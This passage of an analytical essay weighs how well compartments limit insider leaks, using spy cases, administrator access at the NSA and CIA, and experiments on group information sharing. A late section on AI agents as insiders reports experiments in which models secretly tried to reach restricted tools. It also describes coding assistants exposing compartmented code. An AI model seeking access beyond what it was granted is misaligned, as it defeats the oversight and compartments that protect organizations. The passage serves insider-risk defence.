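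How long an insight stays valuable also matters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some give an advantage for only a few weeks, while others may do so for years. A lab could reasonably leave a short-lived trick open to all its researchers and restrict a method it expects to use in several generations of models. But secure buildings and vetting programs can take years to set up, so a lab that might want level 4 or 5 has to start paying for them before it knows which secrets they will protect.

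## Spy and leak cases: how far each insider could reach

The security specialists at RAND's workshop had to estimate what an insider could do, and past spy and leak cases offer a check on their estimates. It helps to compare what each person could open, what their job required and what the organization lost. Compartments might have reduced the loss where someone could open far more than the job required, but need-to-know rules would still have admitted a person whose job required the most damaging secrets.

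### Hanssen and the FBI's case system

Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent, spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia from 1979 until his arrest in 2001, with long breaks. *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), the Webster Commission's official report on the case, estimates that he handed over 26 computer diskettes and 6,000 pages of classified material.

By 1999, Hanssen's job was to carry information between the FBI and a State Department office. He got most of what he sold in this last period from Automated Case Support, a database meant to hold the records of every FBI investigation. Nearly everyone at the FBI could log in, and every employee had a top-secret clearance. Senser (2002), the FBI's head of security, told the Senate that Hanssen needed only his "legitimate" permissions. He doesn't seem to have broken into any files on this system, and unlike Edward Snowden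 later, he was not a system administrator.

The database did have compartments of a sort. An agent could limit a case to the people working on it or to the field office that opened it, and some kinds of case had these limits by default. If someone without access searched for certain intelligence cases, the system hid them and quietly alerted the agent in charge.

The Webster Commission thought these limits worked when people used them properly. That may overstate their strength, since an intern from MIT, testing the system with an ordinary account, opened several restricted files in an afternoon. Many people also didn't use the limits properly. One FBI specialist estimated that half the agents she supported hadn't known they could restrict a case. About 500 of the documents Hanssen opened should have had tighter limits.

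Some restrictions were also incomplete. Staff could file the same document in a restricted case and in an open administrative file, where anyone could read it. They often summarized restricted documents in a field that stayed open, and Hanssen found these summaries "very revealing". His rank at headquarters also gave him access to cases that were supposedly limited to field offices.

But much of what Hanssen read was open to FBI staff generally, so he would still have had plenty of material to sell if every mistake had been fixed. He also learned secrets over lunch and by walking into meetings uninvited, which database settings could not have prevented.

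Hanssen's reach probably also helped him avoid capture. He read the file on another suspected spy and worked out that the FBI had closed that investigation and might start looking elsewhere. He also searched the files for his own name and for the places where he left packages. In the imaginary lab with 20 secrets, wider access makes each leak worse but doesn't affect how long a leaker lasts. Hanssen's case suggests that wider access can also help a leaker last longer.

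### The sources New York kept off the system

The FBI's New York office generally refused to upload certain kinds of national security information to the database, although FBI policy required it. Agents there worried about leaks from restricted files and about what a reader could learn by combining unrestricted ones.

This refusal led to the closest thing in the public record to an official finding that a compartment limited a loss. The Webster Commission wrote that Hanssen had apparently compromised many sources of the Russian intelligence units in the Washington field office. It contrasted this with New York, where he had put only two of the office's human sources in jeopardy. New York had mentioned both in paper documents that it sent to other offices as leads, and information from those documents had ended up in the database.

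The commission had not been asked to assess the damage, and it doesn't say how many sources each office had, so two could have been a small or large share of New York's sources. Hanssen had also worked in New York and had betrayed sources in the 1980s, so the office may have had fewer left to lose. The comparison still has some value because the two New York sources were in danger for the reason the office's agents had feared.

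New York's method had drawbacks. Counterespionage investigators elsewhere also kept their files off the system, and some units built private databases that the FBI's security staff didn't supervise. The commission warned that investigations could suffer if only a few people knew that useful information existed. An official compartment has a list of members and someone in charge, but colleagues may not know that an unofficial one exists. After the attacks of September 2001, by contrast, the FBI opened many restricted cases to all the system's users.

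### Manning's half a million war records

Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave classified files to the website WikiLeaks in 2010. They included over 400,000 records from the Iraq war and over 90,000 from the war in Afghanistan, according to The Washington Times (2017), as well as a large collection of State Department cables from around the world.

An analyst in Iraq needs to read many reports about Iraq, but has a much less obvious need for the whole Afghanistan collection or cables about countries far from either war. If the Army had put each war in its own compartment, Manning could still have taken the Iraq records, about four-fifths of the war records. To protect those, the Army would have had to divide the Iraq records, perhaps by region or month, even though analysts look for patterns across both.

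Classification levels did limit what an insider could take from that network. O'Brien notes in *Witness*, a record of Manning's trial, that it held nothing classified above secret, so even someone who copied every file there would have obtained no top-secret material.

A Pentagon task force reviewed more than 740,000 pages that WikiLeaks was known or believed to have, according to BuzzFeed News' *Here Are The Never-Before-Seen US Government Damage Reports*. The task force didn't expect the Afghan records to have a "significant impact" on US operations, but it concluded that the leaks had put the lives of cooperating Afghans and Iraqis at increased risk.

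US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks, found that the diplomatic cables revealed what the United States knew about its adversaries' hacking, according to the National Security Archive's *FOIA Release Reveals Fusion Cell Assessment of 2010 WikiLeaks Impact* (2020). The command expected those adversaries to change their methods. Like the task force's warning about Afghans and Iraqis, this was a forecast of harm rather than a record of it.

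### Fuchs and Ames were on the list

The German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs came to Los Alamos, the US laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, with a group of British scientists in 1944. He worked on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. In 1945, he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, followed that design closely.

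Need-to-know rules could hardly have kept implosion from Fuchs, because he was helping to work out how to do it. Earlier, in New York, he had studied a method of enriching uranium, and he passed on information about that as well. He may have needed what he learned in each job, but he still knew the first job's secrets when he moved to the second.

David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, also spied for the Soviet Union. He worked on molds for the bomb's explosives, and his sketches were crude compared with what Fuchs supplied. His narrower job limited what he could give away, although his lack of physics training must have limited it too.

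Aldrich Ames had a similarly well-placed job at the CIA. In 1983, he became head of the branch that checked whether the agency's Soviet sources were genuine and whether anyone had exposed them. On June 13, 1985, he gave the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, documents identifying more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) blames the CIA's failures in the case for the loss of virtually all its Soviet sources, ten of whom the Soviets executed.

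The CIA could have divided the work among several officers, each checking a few sources. But an officer who sees only three cases is unlikely to notice that sources in ten cases are disappearing for the same reason. If one person has to see every case, the formal models suggest choosing the person least likely to leak. The CIA chose a man who drank heavily and had once left a briefcase of classified papers on a subway train. In February 1985, two months before he began spying, the CIA's counterintelligence staff recommended moving him to a less sensitive job because he planned to marry a foreign citizen, but the agency kept him in his post.

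Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA employee, was betraying Soviet sources at about the same time. The agency had told him about certain operations to prepare him for a posting in Moscow, then fired him before he went. By 1988, the CIA had counted 16 recruited sources lost in 1985 and 1986. Howard had certainly known about three and might have known about seven more, but his limited access had kept him from knowing about the other six. The CIA could therefore tell that he wasn't responsible for all the losses, and it had to look for another cause.

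### What happened when Ames had less access

In January 1986, the CIA's Soviet division sharply cut the number of people who could see its new cases. Those cases then "appeared to be surviving", according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, but the committee doesn't credit the new limits. Ames had left the division the previous October for full-time Italian lessons, before moving to Rome in July 1986. The sources might have survived because of the limits, because of his departure, or both.

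The apparent improvement may even have helped Ames. Some officials concluded years later that whatever had caused the losses was no longer a problem, so finding it seemed less urgent.

In 1992, when Ames was working on drug trafficking, he wrote to his handlers, "My lack of access frustrates me", and said that simply handing over cables had been easier. This is a rare case of a spy saying that limits on his access reduced what he could deliver, but it was also a convenient excuse, because he was asking the same people for money. When the FBI searched his office in 1993, it found about 144 classified documents, most of them unrelated to his job.

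Compartments also slowed the search for Ames. The CIA kept the first investigative team to four people, partly to avoid alerting a spy. The CIA Inspector General found that "excessive compartmentation" had further separated the agency's counterintelligence center from its security office. In 1991, for example, the staff who gave Ames a polygraph didn't have the results of a background check that raised questions about his spending, and he passed. The Inspector General put at least as much blame on inattentive managers and a lack of staff, so better sharing alone might not have caught him.

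Investigators eventually found that 198 CIA employees had access to the compromised cases, and chose 29 of them for closer attention. With a shorter access list, they would have had fewer people to check.

### Engineers and scientists at companies

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and worked on making graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most AI companies use, run more efficiently. Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026) says he took confidential information about GPUs, Google's own AI chips and the network cards that connect its machines. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he took thousands of pages.

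If Google had kept information about its own chips and its network cards in separate compartments, Ding might have had to explain why he needed access. He could have had a good reason, because the speed of an AI job depends partly on the network. The GPU material was much closer to his normal work, so he would probably have had access to it even with compartments.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge later set aside the espionage counts, finding that the evidence didn't establish that Ding had known or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). In September, the judge sentenced him to a year in prison, minus one day, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution.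 Business Today gives his fine as $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives it as $2,500.

The case against Xuechen Li, a former researcher at Elon Musk's xAI, is much less settled. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of misusing trade secrets, breaking his confidentiality agreement, accessing computers unlawfully and committing fraud. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), the company says he took secrets about its AI model, Grok, to bring to OpenAI, and that he admitted the theft in writing.

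Li was one of xAI's first engineers. Early engineers often build or review most of a company's important systems, so a compartment added later might have done little to limit what he already knew.

The suit against Li and an FBI investigation were both ongoing in June 2026, according to heise online's *AI secrets*. That month, a judge dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI for the second time and didn't let xAI revise it again. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports the judge's view that asking a new hire about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft. The ruling didn't decide whether Li had taken anything.

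Yu Xue, a senior scientist at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, had access to "a wide array of trade secret information", according to Fortune's *Five Charged in U.S. With Stealing Secrets From GlaxoSmithKline* (2016). Prosecutors said the stolen material covered drugs, some still in development, for cancer and other serious diseases. Xue later pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets for a Chinese company she had helped create, according to the Justice Department's *Former GlaxoSmithKline Scientist Pleads Guilty to Stealing Trade Secrets*.

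The indictment, published by the Justice Department, counts even abandoned GlaxoSmithKline projects as trade secrets because the company could revive them. A drug company that restricts its active projects but leaves old ones open to everyone may therefore be exposing many trade secrets. But access to old projects also lets chemists learn which compounds have already failed.

### The cases side by side

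| Insider | What they could open | What the job required | Known or alleged loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanssen, FBI | Most of the FBI's case database | Files for his liaison work | About 6,000 pages and 26 diskettes, including the names of sources |
| Manning, US Army | A secret-level network with military reports and diplomatic cables | Mainly reports about Iraq | Over 490,000 war records, plus cables |
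| Fuchs, Los Alamos | The plutonium bomb's design | Much of the same design | A detailed description of the bomb |
| Ames, CIA | Virtually all Soviet cases | Much the same cases | Over 100 Soviet and East European cases, with ten sources executed |
| Ding, Google | Files on GPUs, Google's AI chips and network cards | Material on GPUs, and perhaps some of the rest | Thousands of pages |
| Li, xAI | Unclear, but probably broad | Unclear | Secrets about Grok, according to xAI |
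| Xue, GlaxoSmithKline | Secrets from a wide range of work | Her own research and management | Information on several drugs |

Compartments could have helped most with Hanssen, whose job required only a small part of the files he could open. They could have kept the cables from Manning and perhaps some of the chip files from Ding. They would have done little to limit Fuchs, or Ames while he ran his branch.

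The amount an insider takes is a poor guide to the harm. Manning leaked nearly half a million war records, and the Pentagon expected no significant effect on its operations in Afghanistan. Ames carried five to seven pounds of paper out of CIA headquarters in June 1985 and crippled the agency's work against the Soviet Union. So an organization could cut the average employee's access by 90% and gain very little if 198 people could still see the names of its sources.

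### Only the insiders who got caught

Everyone in the table was caught or, in Li's case, accused. Hanssen's first period of spying shows how much investigators can miss. He made three deliveries between 1979 and 1981, and the authorities learned of them only when he told them after his arrest two decades later.

The Webster Commission cites 80 espionage convictions among federal employees and contractors between 1982 and 1999, or fewer than five a year. If about three million people had access to classified information, as in 2019, that would be roughly one conviction a year for every 660,000 people. The 20-secret lab has an assumed leak rate of one person in 1,000 each year. The rates differ partly because the lab's would include people who talk to journalists or take secrets to a new employer. But either the lab's rate is very pessimistic for government staff, or convictions miss most leaks.

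Famous cases may also exaggerate how much reach matters. Someone who copies an entire database will almost certainly attract an inquiry, but a clerk who sells one minor file may never do so. The best-known insiders would therefore tend to have unusually broad access even if most leakers didn't.

Most of the damage estimates come from parties with a stake in the figure. Prosecutors want a serious sentence, companies want compensation, and an agency may play down a loss that embarrasses it. In the GlaxoSmithKline case, according to the complaint, rivals might pay millions of dollars for the stolen information, while according to the indictment, the company typically spent over $1 billion to develop each product. Both can be true, but they measure the loss very differently, one by what a buyer would pay and the other by what development costs.

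Officials also tend to describe the damage in superlatives. The Webster Commission called Hanssen's spying "possibly the worst intelligence disaster in U.S. history". It also quoted a secretary of defense who could not "conceive of a greater harm to national security" than what Jonathan Pollard, who spied for Israel, had done. The losses from each case can't simply be added together either, because Ames and Hanssen gave the Soviets some of the same names in 1985. If a compartment had kept those names from only one of them, the Soviets would still have got them from the other.

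The largest gap in the evidence is that no one has counted the attempts that compartments stopped. A spy who can't open a file leaves no stolen document behind. The FBI's database could record some failed attempts, because it alerted the agent in charge when an outsider searched for certain hidden cases. Most of those alerts probably came from colleagues who were curious or had a good reason to look. But a lab that kept similar records and asked people why they had tried to get access could begin to estimate how many thefts its compartments prevent and how often they block someone who needs the information.

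## System administrators who can open every compartment

Robert Hanssen read the FBI's case files with an ordinary employee's permissions, so stricter permissions could have kept many of those files from him. Permissions are a weaker defense against system administrators, the people who run an organization's computers, because administrators often control those permissions.

### Permission to read a file and power over the machine

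Suppose a lab keeps a training recipe in a folder that only 12 researchers may open. When someone tries to open the folder, the server checks their name against a list, which is itself a file on the server. An administrator who isn't on the list and has no need to know can usually still read the recipe by changing the list, resetting a researcher's password or restoring a backup copy of the folder.

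An access list sets out who should read a file, but the administrators who run the server can change or get around it. If the list for the recipe has 12 names and five other people administer the server, 17 people can reach the recipe, but a manager who checks the list will miss the five administrators.

An organization can't just take this access away from administrators, because someone has to replace failed disks, move files to new servers and recover documents people delete by mistake. Paper files had a similar weakness, since a locksmith could open any safe in the building, but he had to open the safes one at a time and carry the paper out.

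### Edward Snowden's reach and its limits

Edward Snowden was a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In 2012, he became a systems administrator at its Hawaii site. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he began downloading files in bulk that July and eventually removed about 1.5 million classified documents. The documents came from the NSA's internal network and from the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS), a top-secret network that many agencies share.

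Snowden used his administrator's privileges to search colleagues' personal network drives, which went beyond what his job required. Because his job included moving large amounts of data between servers, his copying set off no alerts. When a fellow administrator asked why his drive was so much fuller than other people's, he described a task that fit his duties.

Even so, Snowden couldn't open everything. He asked several co-workers for their credentials to get information he couldn't open himself. In March 2013, he took a new contracting job as an analyst, which gave him access to more documents, and he took many of those too. The CIA had refused him access to its information in 2010 because of an entry in a shared security database.

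Some internal barriers therefore worked, at least until a colleague or a new job got him past them. The public version of the review doesn't list what he couldn't reach, so we can't tell from it whether the NSA's most sensitive compartments kept him out.

The House Intelligence Committee was openly hostile to Snowden, and its staff didn't interview him or speak directly to his co-workers. But its account of his access relies heavily on the NSA's reconstruction of what he did on the agency's networks, and that reconstruction is probably more reliable than the committee's judgments of his character.

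Wide access also made the damage hard to measure. By August 2016, the press had published or cited less than 0.1% of the 1.5 million documents. The Defense Department still reviewed all of them because it couldn't be sure which ones foreign governments had.

### Shared passwords at the CIA

The CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence built hacking tools on its own software development network. In March 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had some of them and began publishing documents about them as Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen the data in the spring of 2016. The task force didn't name the employee, but security expert Bruce Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* (2020) connects its findings to the trial of Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer. A jury convicted Schulte in 2022.

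Users of the network shared administrator-level passwords, which gave ordinary programmers an administrator's power. Sharing passwords would also have made any log less useful, because a log shows which account opened a file but not who was using it. Most of the sensitive tools weren't in compartments, and old data stayed available to users indefinitely.

The CIA didn't monitor what users did on the network, so it didn't notice the theft for about a year. The task force admitted that if a foreign government had taken the tools and kept quiet, the agency might still not know. The task force could narrow the amount stolen only to between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

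The final versions of the tools were in a better-protected folder called Gold, and the task force was moderately confident that WikiLeaks didn't have it. WikiLeaks had published older material even though Gold held newer versions that were easier to exploit. This suggests that an internal barrier can help even on a badly run network. But Gold was also several terabytes, which made it harder to copy and may partly explain why WikiLeaks didn't seem to have it.

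The network had met all of the CIA's security requirements at the time. The task force blamed a culture that "too often prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security". It recommended separating the knowledge, the tools and the people who worked on them, with strict need-to-know for the most dangerous tools. The task force was investigating a theft, and the public parts of its report don't estimate how much those barriers would have slowed the programmers.

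### Jack Teixeira and the supervisors who knew

Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He needed access to JWICS to do that work, and his login also let him read the intelligence on it. He began posting classified information on the chat service Discord as early as February 2022. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and he pleaded guilty the following year.

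The Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) states that computer specialists need access to a system to maintain it but "do not require access to intelligence content or products". Teixeira's unit nevertheless encouraged its computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The inspector general found that the briefings revealed more than the staff needed to know and made it harder to question anyone's need-to-know.

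Members of the unit noticed Teixeira's behavior four times:

- In July or August 2022, someone saw him viewing intelligence on top-secret sites. His supervisor heard about it, but nobody made a written record.
- In September, a colleague saw him copying something from an intelligence product onto a sticky note. Superiors told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what it said or whether he had destroyed it.
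- In October, he asked unusually detailed questions at a briefing and seemed to know things he shouldn't have. He got an order to stop his "deep dives".
- In January 2023, a colleague saw him viewing intelligence again. Security officials finally heard about the problem, but only in a much milder version.

Three people knew they had to report these incidents and deliberately did not. The Department of the Air Force Inspector General found that some members of the unit feared security officials would "overreact", and estimated that a proper report could have shortened the leak by several months. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from staff sergeant to colonel, according to Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations* (2023).

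Teixeira doesn't seem to have needed an administrator's powers. According to the findings, he browsed intelligence sites, and some of his colleagues believed that anyone with a clearance and a login could read whatever they found there. The traditional approach relies on whoever holds a document to check that a colleague needs to see it. That works for a paper file, but nobody is there to check when someone opens a web page. The inspector general concluded that this approach was no longer sufficient.

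These cases call for different remedies. Employing fewer administrators might have helped against Snowden. The CIA first had to stop treating every programmer as an administrator. Teixeira's unit needed to limit what a maintenance login could open, and to report him.

### The NSA's plan to cut 90% of its administrators

In August 2013, two months after Snowden's first disclosures, NSA director Keith Alexander said the agency was cutting its system administrators by about 90%. Snowden had been one of about 1,000, according to The Fiscal Times, so the plan would have left roughly 100. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the cuts would take several years, as the agency moved to a cloud system and automated work that people had been doing.

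In *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, Schneier (2013) doubted that anyone could automate so much of the job, or that doing so would improve security. He argued that an agency with that much computing power would always need thousands of trusted people to run it, and that some of them would leak. Even if he was right about staffing, a smaller cut would still have reduced the number of people who could take everything.

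Three years later, the Department of Defense Inspector General's audit, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), covered seven of the NSA's 40 security initiatives. The agency had carried out two of the seven, partly carried out two more and failed to carry out three effectively. One of those three was to reduce the number of privileged users, who include system administrators and others with more access than normal work requires.

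The NSA recorded its reduction in privileged users as complete in July 2013, but it hadn't known how many it had before it started. It had tracked them in a manually kept spreadsheet, which it no longer had when the auditors asked for it. The agency took privileged access away from some users and made them apply to get it back. The number of privileged users then rose steadily.

The NSA had a similar problem with data transfer agents, who are authorized to move data on and off systems with removable media. Its list of agents had become corrupted, so in January 2014 the agency asked everyone who wanted the role to apply. It received fewer applications than its unsupported estimate of how many agents it had. It counted the difference as a reduction in agents, but the number of approved agents grew over the next 12 months.

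The public version of the audit redacts the numbers. The audit also counted privileged users rather than administrators' jobs, so it doesn't directly test whether Alexander cut 90% of those jobs. But it seems unlikely that the agency made such a large cut while the number of privileged users was increasing.

The NSA told the auditors that its progress was "a good news story" and that it had acted quickly because the danger was urgent. That is a fair defense of the first few months, but a weaker defense of reporting unfinished work as finished, because Congress and the agency's own leaders would have underestimated the risk.

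Other agencies were slow too. According to the House Intelligence Committee, the CIA's inspector general found in August 2016 that the agency still didn't require general or privileged users to give a second proof of identity, such as a physical token. In 2020, Senator Ron Wyden warned that JWICS still lacked this protection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CIA Report Slammed Agency’s Security as “Woefully Lax”*. Air Force inspectors later collected the views of 199 members of Teixeira's wing, and 80% thought their security training was ineffective. Some described trusting co-workers without checking their access or need-to-know.

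### Two people, separate keys, expiring access and logs

Under a two-person rule, an administrator can't do certain things unless a colleague takes part. Congress told the NSA to apply such a rule to its most powerful administrators and to some in the tier below. In theory, this reduces risk much more than cutting the number of administrators. In the lab with 20 secrets, going from ten administrators to one would lower the yearly chance of losing everything from 1% to 0.1%. Keeping all ten under a two-person rule, so that two would have to conspire, would lower it to less than 0.005%.

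The second person may not be paying attention. Several of Snowden's co-workers gave him their credentials without realizing what he was doing, and people that trusting might also approve a request they didn't understand. The rule also requires extra staff. Teixeira's night crew had three people, and individuals sometimes worked alone in parts of the building for hours. The NSA had a two-person rule for its data centers, but the Department of Defense Inspector General's auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited.

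Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it, but an administrator without the key can still store, move and back up the file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that each compartment have its own keys and, where feasible, its own system for managing them. If compartments share one key system, whoever runs it can open all of them.

But a program has to decrypt a file before it can use it, so the people who run the machine may be able to read the file while the program is working. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest also encrypting the machine's working memory where the hardware allows it. Someone has to run each key system, so encryption moves the power to open files to different people without eliminating it. An organization that loses a key may also lose the files.

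Time-limited privileges give administrators extra access for a particular task and then remove it automatically, much as Anthropic does for staff who need its model weights. An attacker who steals an administrator's password when no extra access is active gets very little. The limits would have done less to stop Snowden, whose regular duties gave him a good reason to request access repeatedly. They also depend on an approver who understands the task well enough to know when to refuse.

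Logs of who did what can deter people who expect someone to read them. After a theft, they can also show what is missing, which the CIA could only guess. An administrator may be able to alter ordinary logs, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend writing the most important ones to media that nobody can erase. But a dishonest transfer can look the same as an honest one in a log, so someone has to know what normal work looks like and have time to check. That person also gains a broad view of the organization.

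The House Intelligence Committee thought simpler measures would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took. Its examples included disabling removable media for staff who didn't need it and requiring two people to carry out any transfer that used it. These controls limit what an administrator can carry out of the building, but he can still read the same files.

### Administrators and AI agents at AI labs

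An AI lab's cluster administrators assign machines to jobs, replace broken hardware and keep the storage working. A training run combines code, data and weights that may come from several teams. The administrators could therefore reach all of it, even if the teams can't see one another's work, and their access grows as more teams share the cluster.

AI tools can have wide access too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant may use more of a company's code than any one employee can, because the company trained it on that code or it can search the code when it answers. It may then reveal compartmented material to people who aren't cleared for it.

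This could happen by accident in the imaginary company where ALPINE holds the training recipe and SUMMIT chooses the data. Suppose the company trains an assistant on all its code. A SUMMIT engineer starts writing a routine script, and the assistant completes it with settings from ALPINE's recipe. The engineer hasn't broken a rule, and ALPINE's logs contain no record of access from SUMMIT.

If the assistant searches files when it answers, the company can limit each search to what the person asking may open. An assistant that learned the recipe in training is much harder to fix, because the recipe isn't in a separate file that the company can lock. The company could train a different assistant for each compartment, but each would have less information to draw on, and all of them would need maintenance. The ban on outside coding assistants at RAND's level 4 keeps code from leaving the company,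 but it doesn't stop an internal assistant from passing secrets between teams.

Outsiders can also exploit these tools. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, researchers showed in 2025 that a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat, a widely used coding assistant, could expose code and passwords from private projects.

An AI agent can open files, run programs and change systems. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that the US government should treat AI models with such access as potential insiders. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, had over 1.3 million users by mid-2026, and the agents that staff build on it can work with some of the department's most sensitive unclassified data. If one user in 1,000 had set up an agent, there would be 1,300 agents, more than the NSA had administrators in 2013. Other AI models run on the department's classified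 networks.

Most insider-risk rules define an insider as a person, so the usual vetting and monitoring may not cover an AI agent. Pistillo and colleagues point to experiments in which models secretly tried to access restricted tools, though they caution that behavior in an artificial test doesn't show what a model will do at work. They recommend testing models in realistic conditions, monitoring them continuously and limiting the harm they can do if monitoring fails. Some of the researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests models for such behavior, so they have a professional interest in this advice, but it is sensible and close to what agencies already do with people.

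Agents that work as administrators may all fail in the same way if they run on the same model, like the circles of friends who leak together in the formal example. Human administrators have different motives and weaknesses, so a trick that fools one may not fool the others. Putting a separate copy of the model in each compartment limits what each copy can read, but a single flaw in the model could still expose every compartment.

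The safest arrangement is to give an agent no more access than the person who assigned its task, and to end that access when the task is done. This preserves the compartments but loses much of the benefit of wider access. For example, an agent that could read every experiment log might warn a researcher that another team's training run had already failed for the same reason. A lab could allow such an agent to send only short warnings, much as a drug company can ask a yes-or-no question about a blinded trial. The lab would need to make sure the warnings didn't reveal the other team's method.

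## Experiments on groups that share more or less

Experimenters can measure some of the effects of sharing on honest colleagues' work by controlling who sees what and comparing the results. Leak cases can show what an insider took, but not these effects. The experiments don't include spies, so they don't measure how sharing affects security.

### When each person holds different facts

Stasser and Titus asked 228 students, in groups of four, to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president (*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, 1985). Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In some groups, everyone read all the facts. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones. Each member got a different pair, so the group together still had all the facts.

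Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A. When the facts were divided among the members, only seven of the 38 groups that reached a decision (18%) chose it. Discussion didn't move the students in these groups toward A. About 23% preferred it beforehand and about 19% afterward, even though the instructions had warned them that their colleagues might know different things.

One reason is that a fact known to more people has more chances to be mentioned. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. People also tend to argue for the candidate they already like. All seven groups that chose A despite the split had at least two members who favored him from the start.

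Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile, because the best answer appears only when members combine what they know. Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years found that groups whose members held different facts often missed the best answer. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts that everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected how good their decisions were.

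The students could tell each other anything, but in the imaginary company where ALPINE holds the training recipe, Dr. Chen can't ask the ALPINE team an open question, so she would presumably do worse. A lab also can't undo the loss just by putting people from two compartments in a room for an afternoon, since they may spend the time discussing what both sides already know.

Stasser and Titus arranged the facts to mislead people. If each member had read a fair sample of candidate A's good and bad points, most would probably have preferred A before the discussion began. A lab that divides its secrets by topic isn't trying to mislead its staff, so what each person knows will often favor the right choice. The experiment shows how badly a group can do when its members' partial knowledge misleads them, but not how often that happens.

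Strangers may also be unusually bad at pooling what each of them knows. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups evidence about a case and asked them to identify the suspect. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same evidence, but when each member had unique clues, groups that included people who knew each other did best because they pooled their information. Colleagues in a lab usually know each other, but strict compartments can prevent that. At RAND's level 5, for example, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE.

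### When people search for something new

The students already had all the facts they needed, but researchers are often looking for something nobody has found yet, and sharing can harm that search. In a 2007 simulation by Lazer and Friedman, the faster a network spread information, the worse its members did in the long run. When a fairly good solution appears early in a fast network, everyone copies it and stops looking elsewhere, so nobody finds a much better one that looked worse at first.

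Experiments with people have produced contradictory results. Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 worked on a complex problem. People who could see others' solutions did better on average than people who worked alone. Networks that spread information quickly also did better than slow ones, even on a problem that should have favored the slow ones.

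Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, found the opposite with 180 data scientists. They ran eight trials, each with two groups working on the same problem. In one trial, participants had to predict a company's weekly sales by choosing which of 14 variables to use, which gave them 16,384 combinations. In each trial, one group saw a leaderboard of its four best solutions. Members of the other group formed a ring, and each saw only the solutions of their four nearest neighbors.

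After the first of 15 rounds, the average solution was 69% better in the fully connected groups than in the ring. By the end, the ring had the better top solution in all eight trials, by 20% on average. It found the best possible answer in four of them, while the connected groups never found it. People in both groups tried new ideas equally often, but those in the ring tried them in more varied places.

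The rules of the task probably contributed to this result. Participants exploring on their own could change only one variable at a time, and the software undid any change that made their model worse. But they could copy any visible solution in one step, which made popular solutions easier to adopt than to leave. People tend to converge on similar solutions even without these rules. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008), people guessed numbers and saw their neighbors' scores, and the groups tended to settle on similar answers even when a different one was just as good.

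Much of the disagreement may come from how people use the information. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) found that groups do better in networks that spread information slowly if people copy the best performer they can see, but better in fast networks if people copy the most common solution.

*Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) simulated groups of 16 whose members had different skills. When members only copied their neighbors' solutions, a sparse network did better than a fully connected one, and the fully connected group's best solution was worse than the best its members would have found working alone. When each member instead asked neighbors to suggest improvements to its own solution, the fully connected network did better. The simulation can't show whether real researchers more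 often copy solutions or ask for improvements.

Compartments restrict collaboration more than copying. Dr. Chen can get an approved summary of ALPINE's results and act on it, which is a form of copying, but she can't ask an ALPINE researcher what they would try in her place. A lab that shares only summaries between compartments therefore keeps the kind of sharing that reduces variety and loses much of the kind that produces new ideas.

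### Taking breaks from each other

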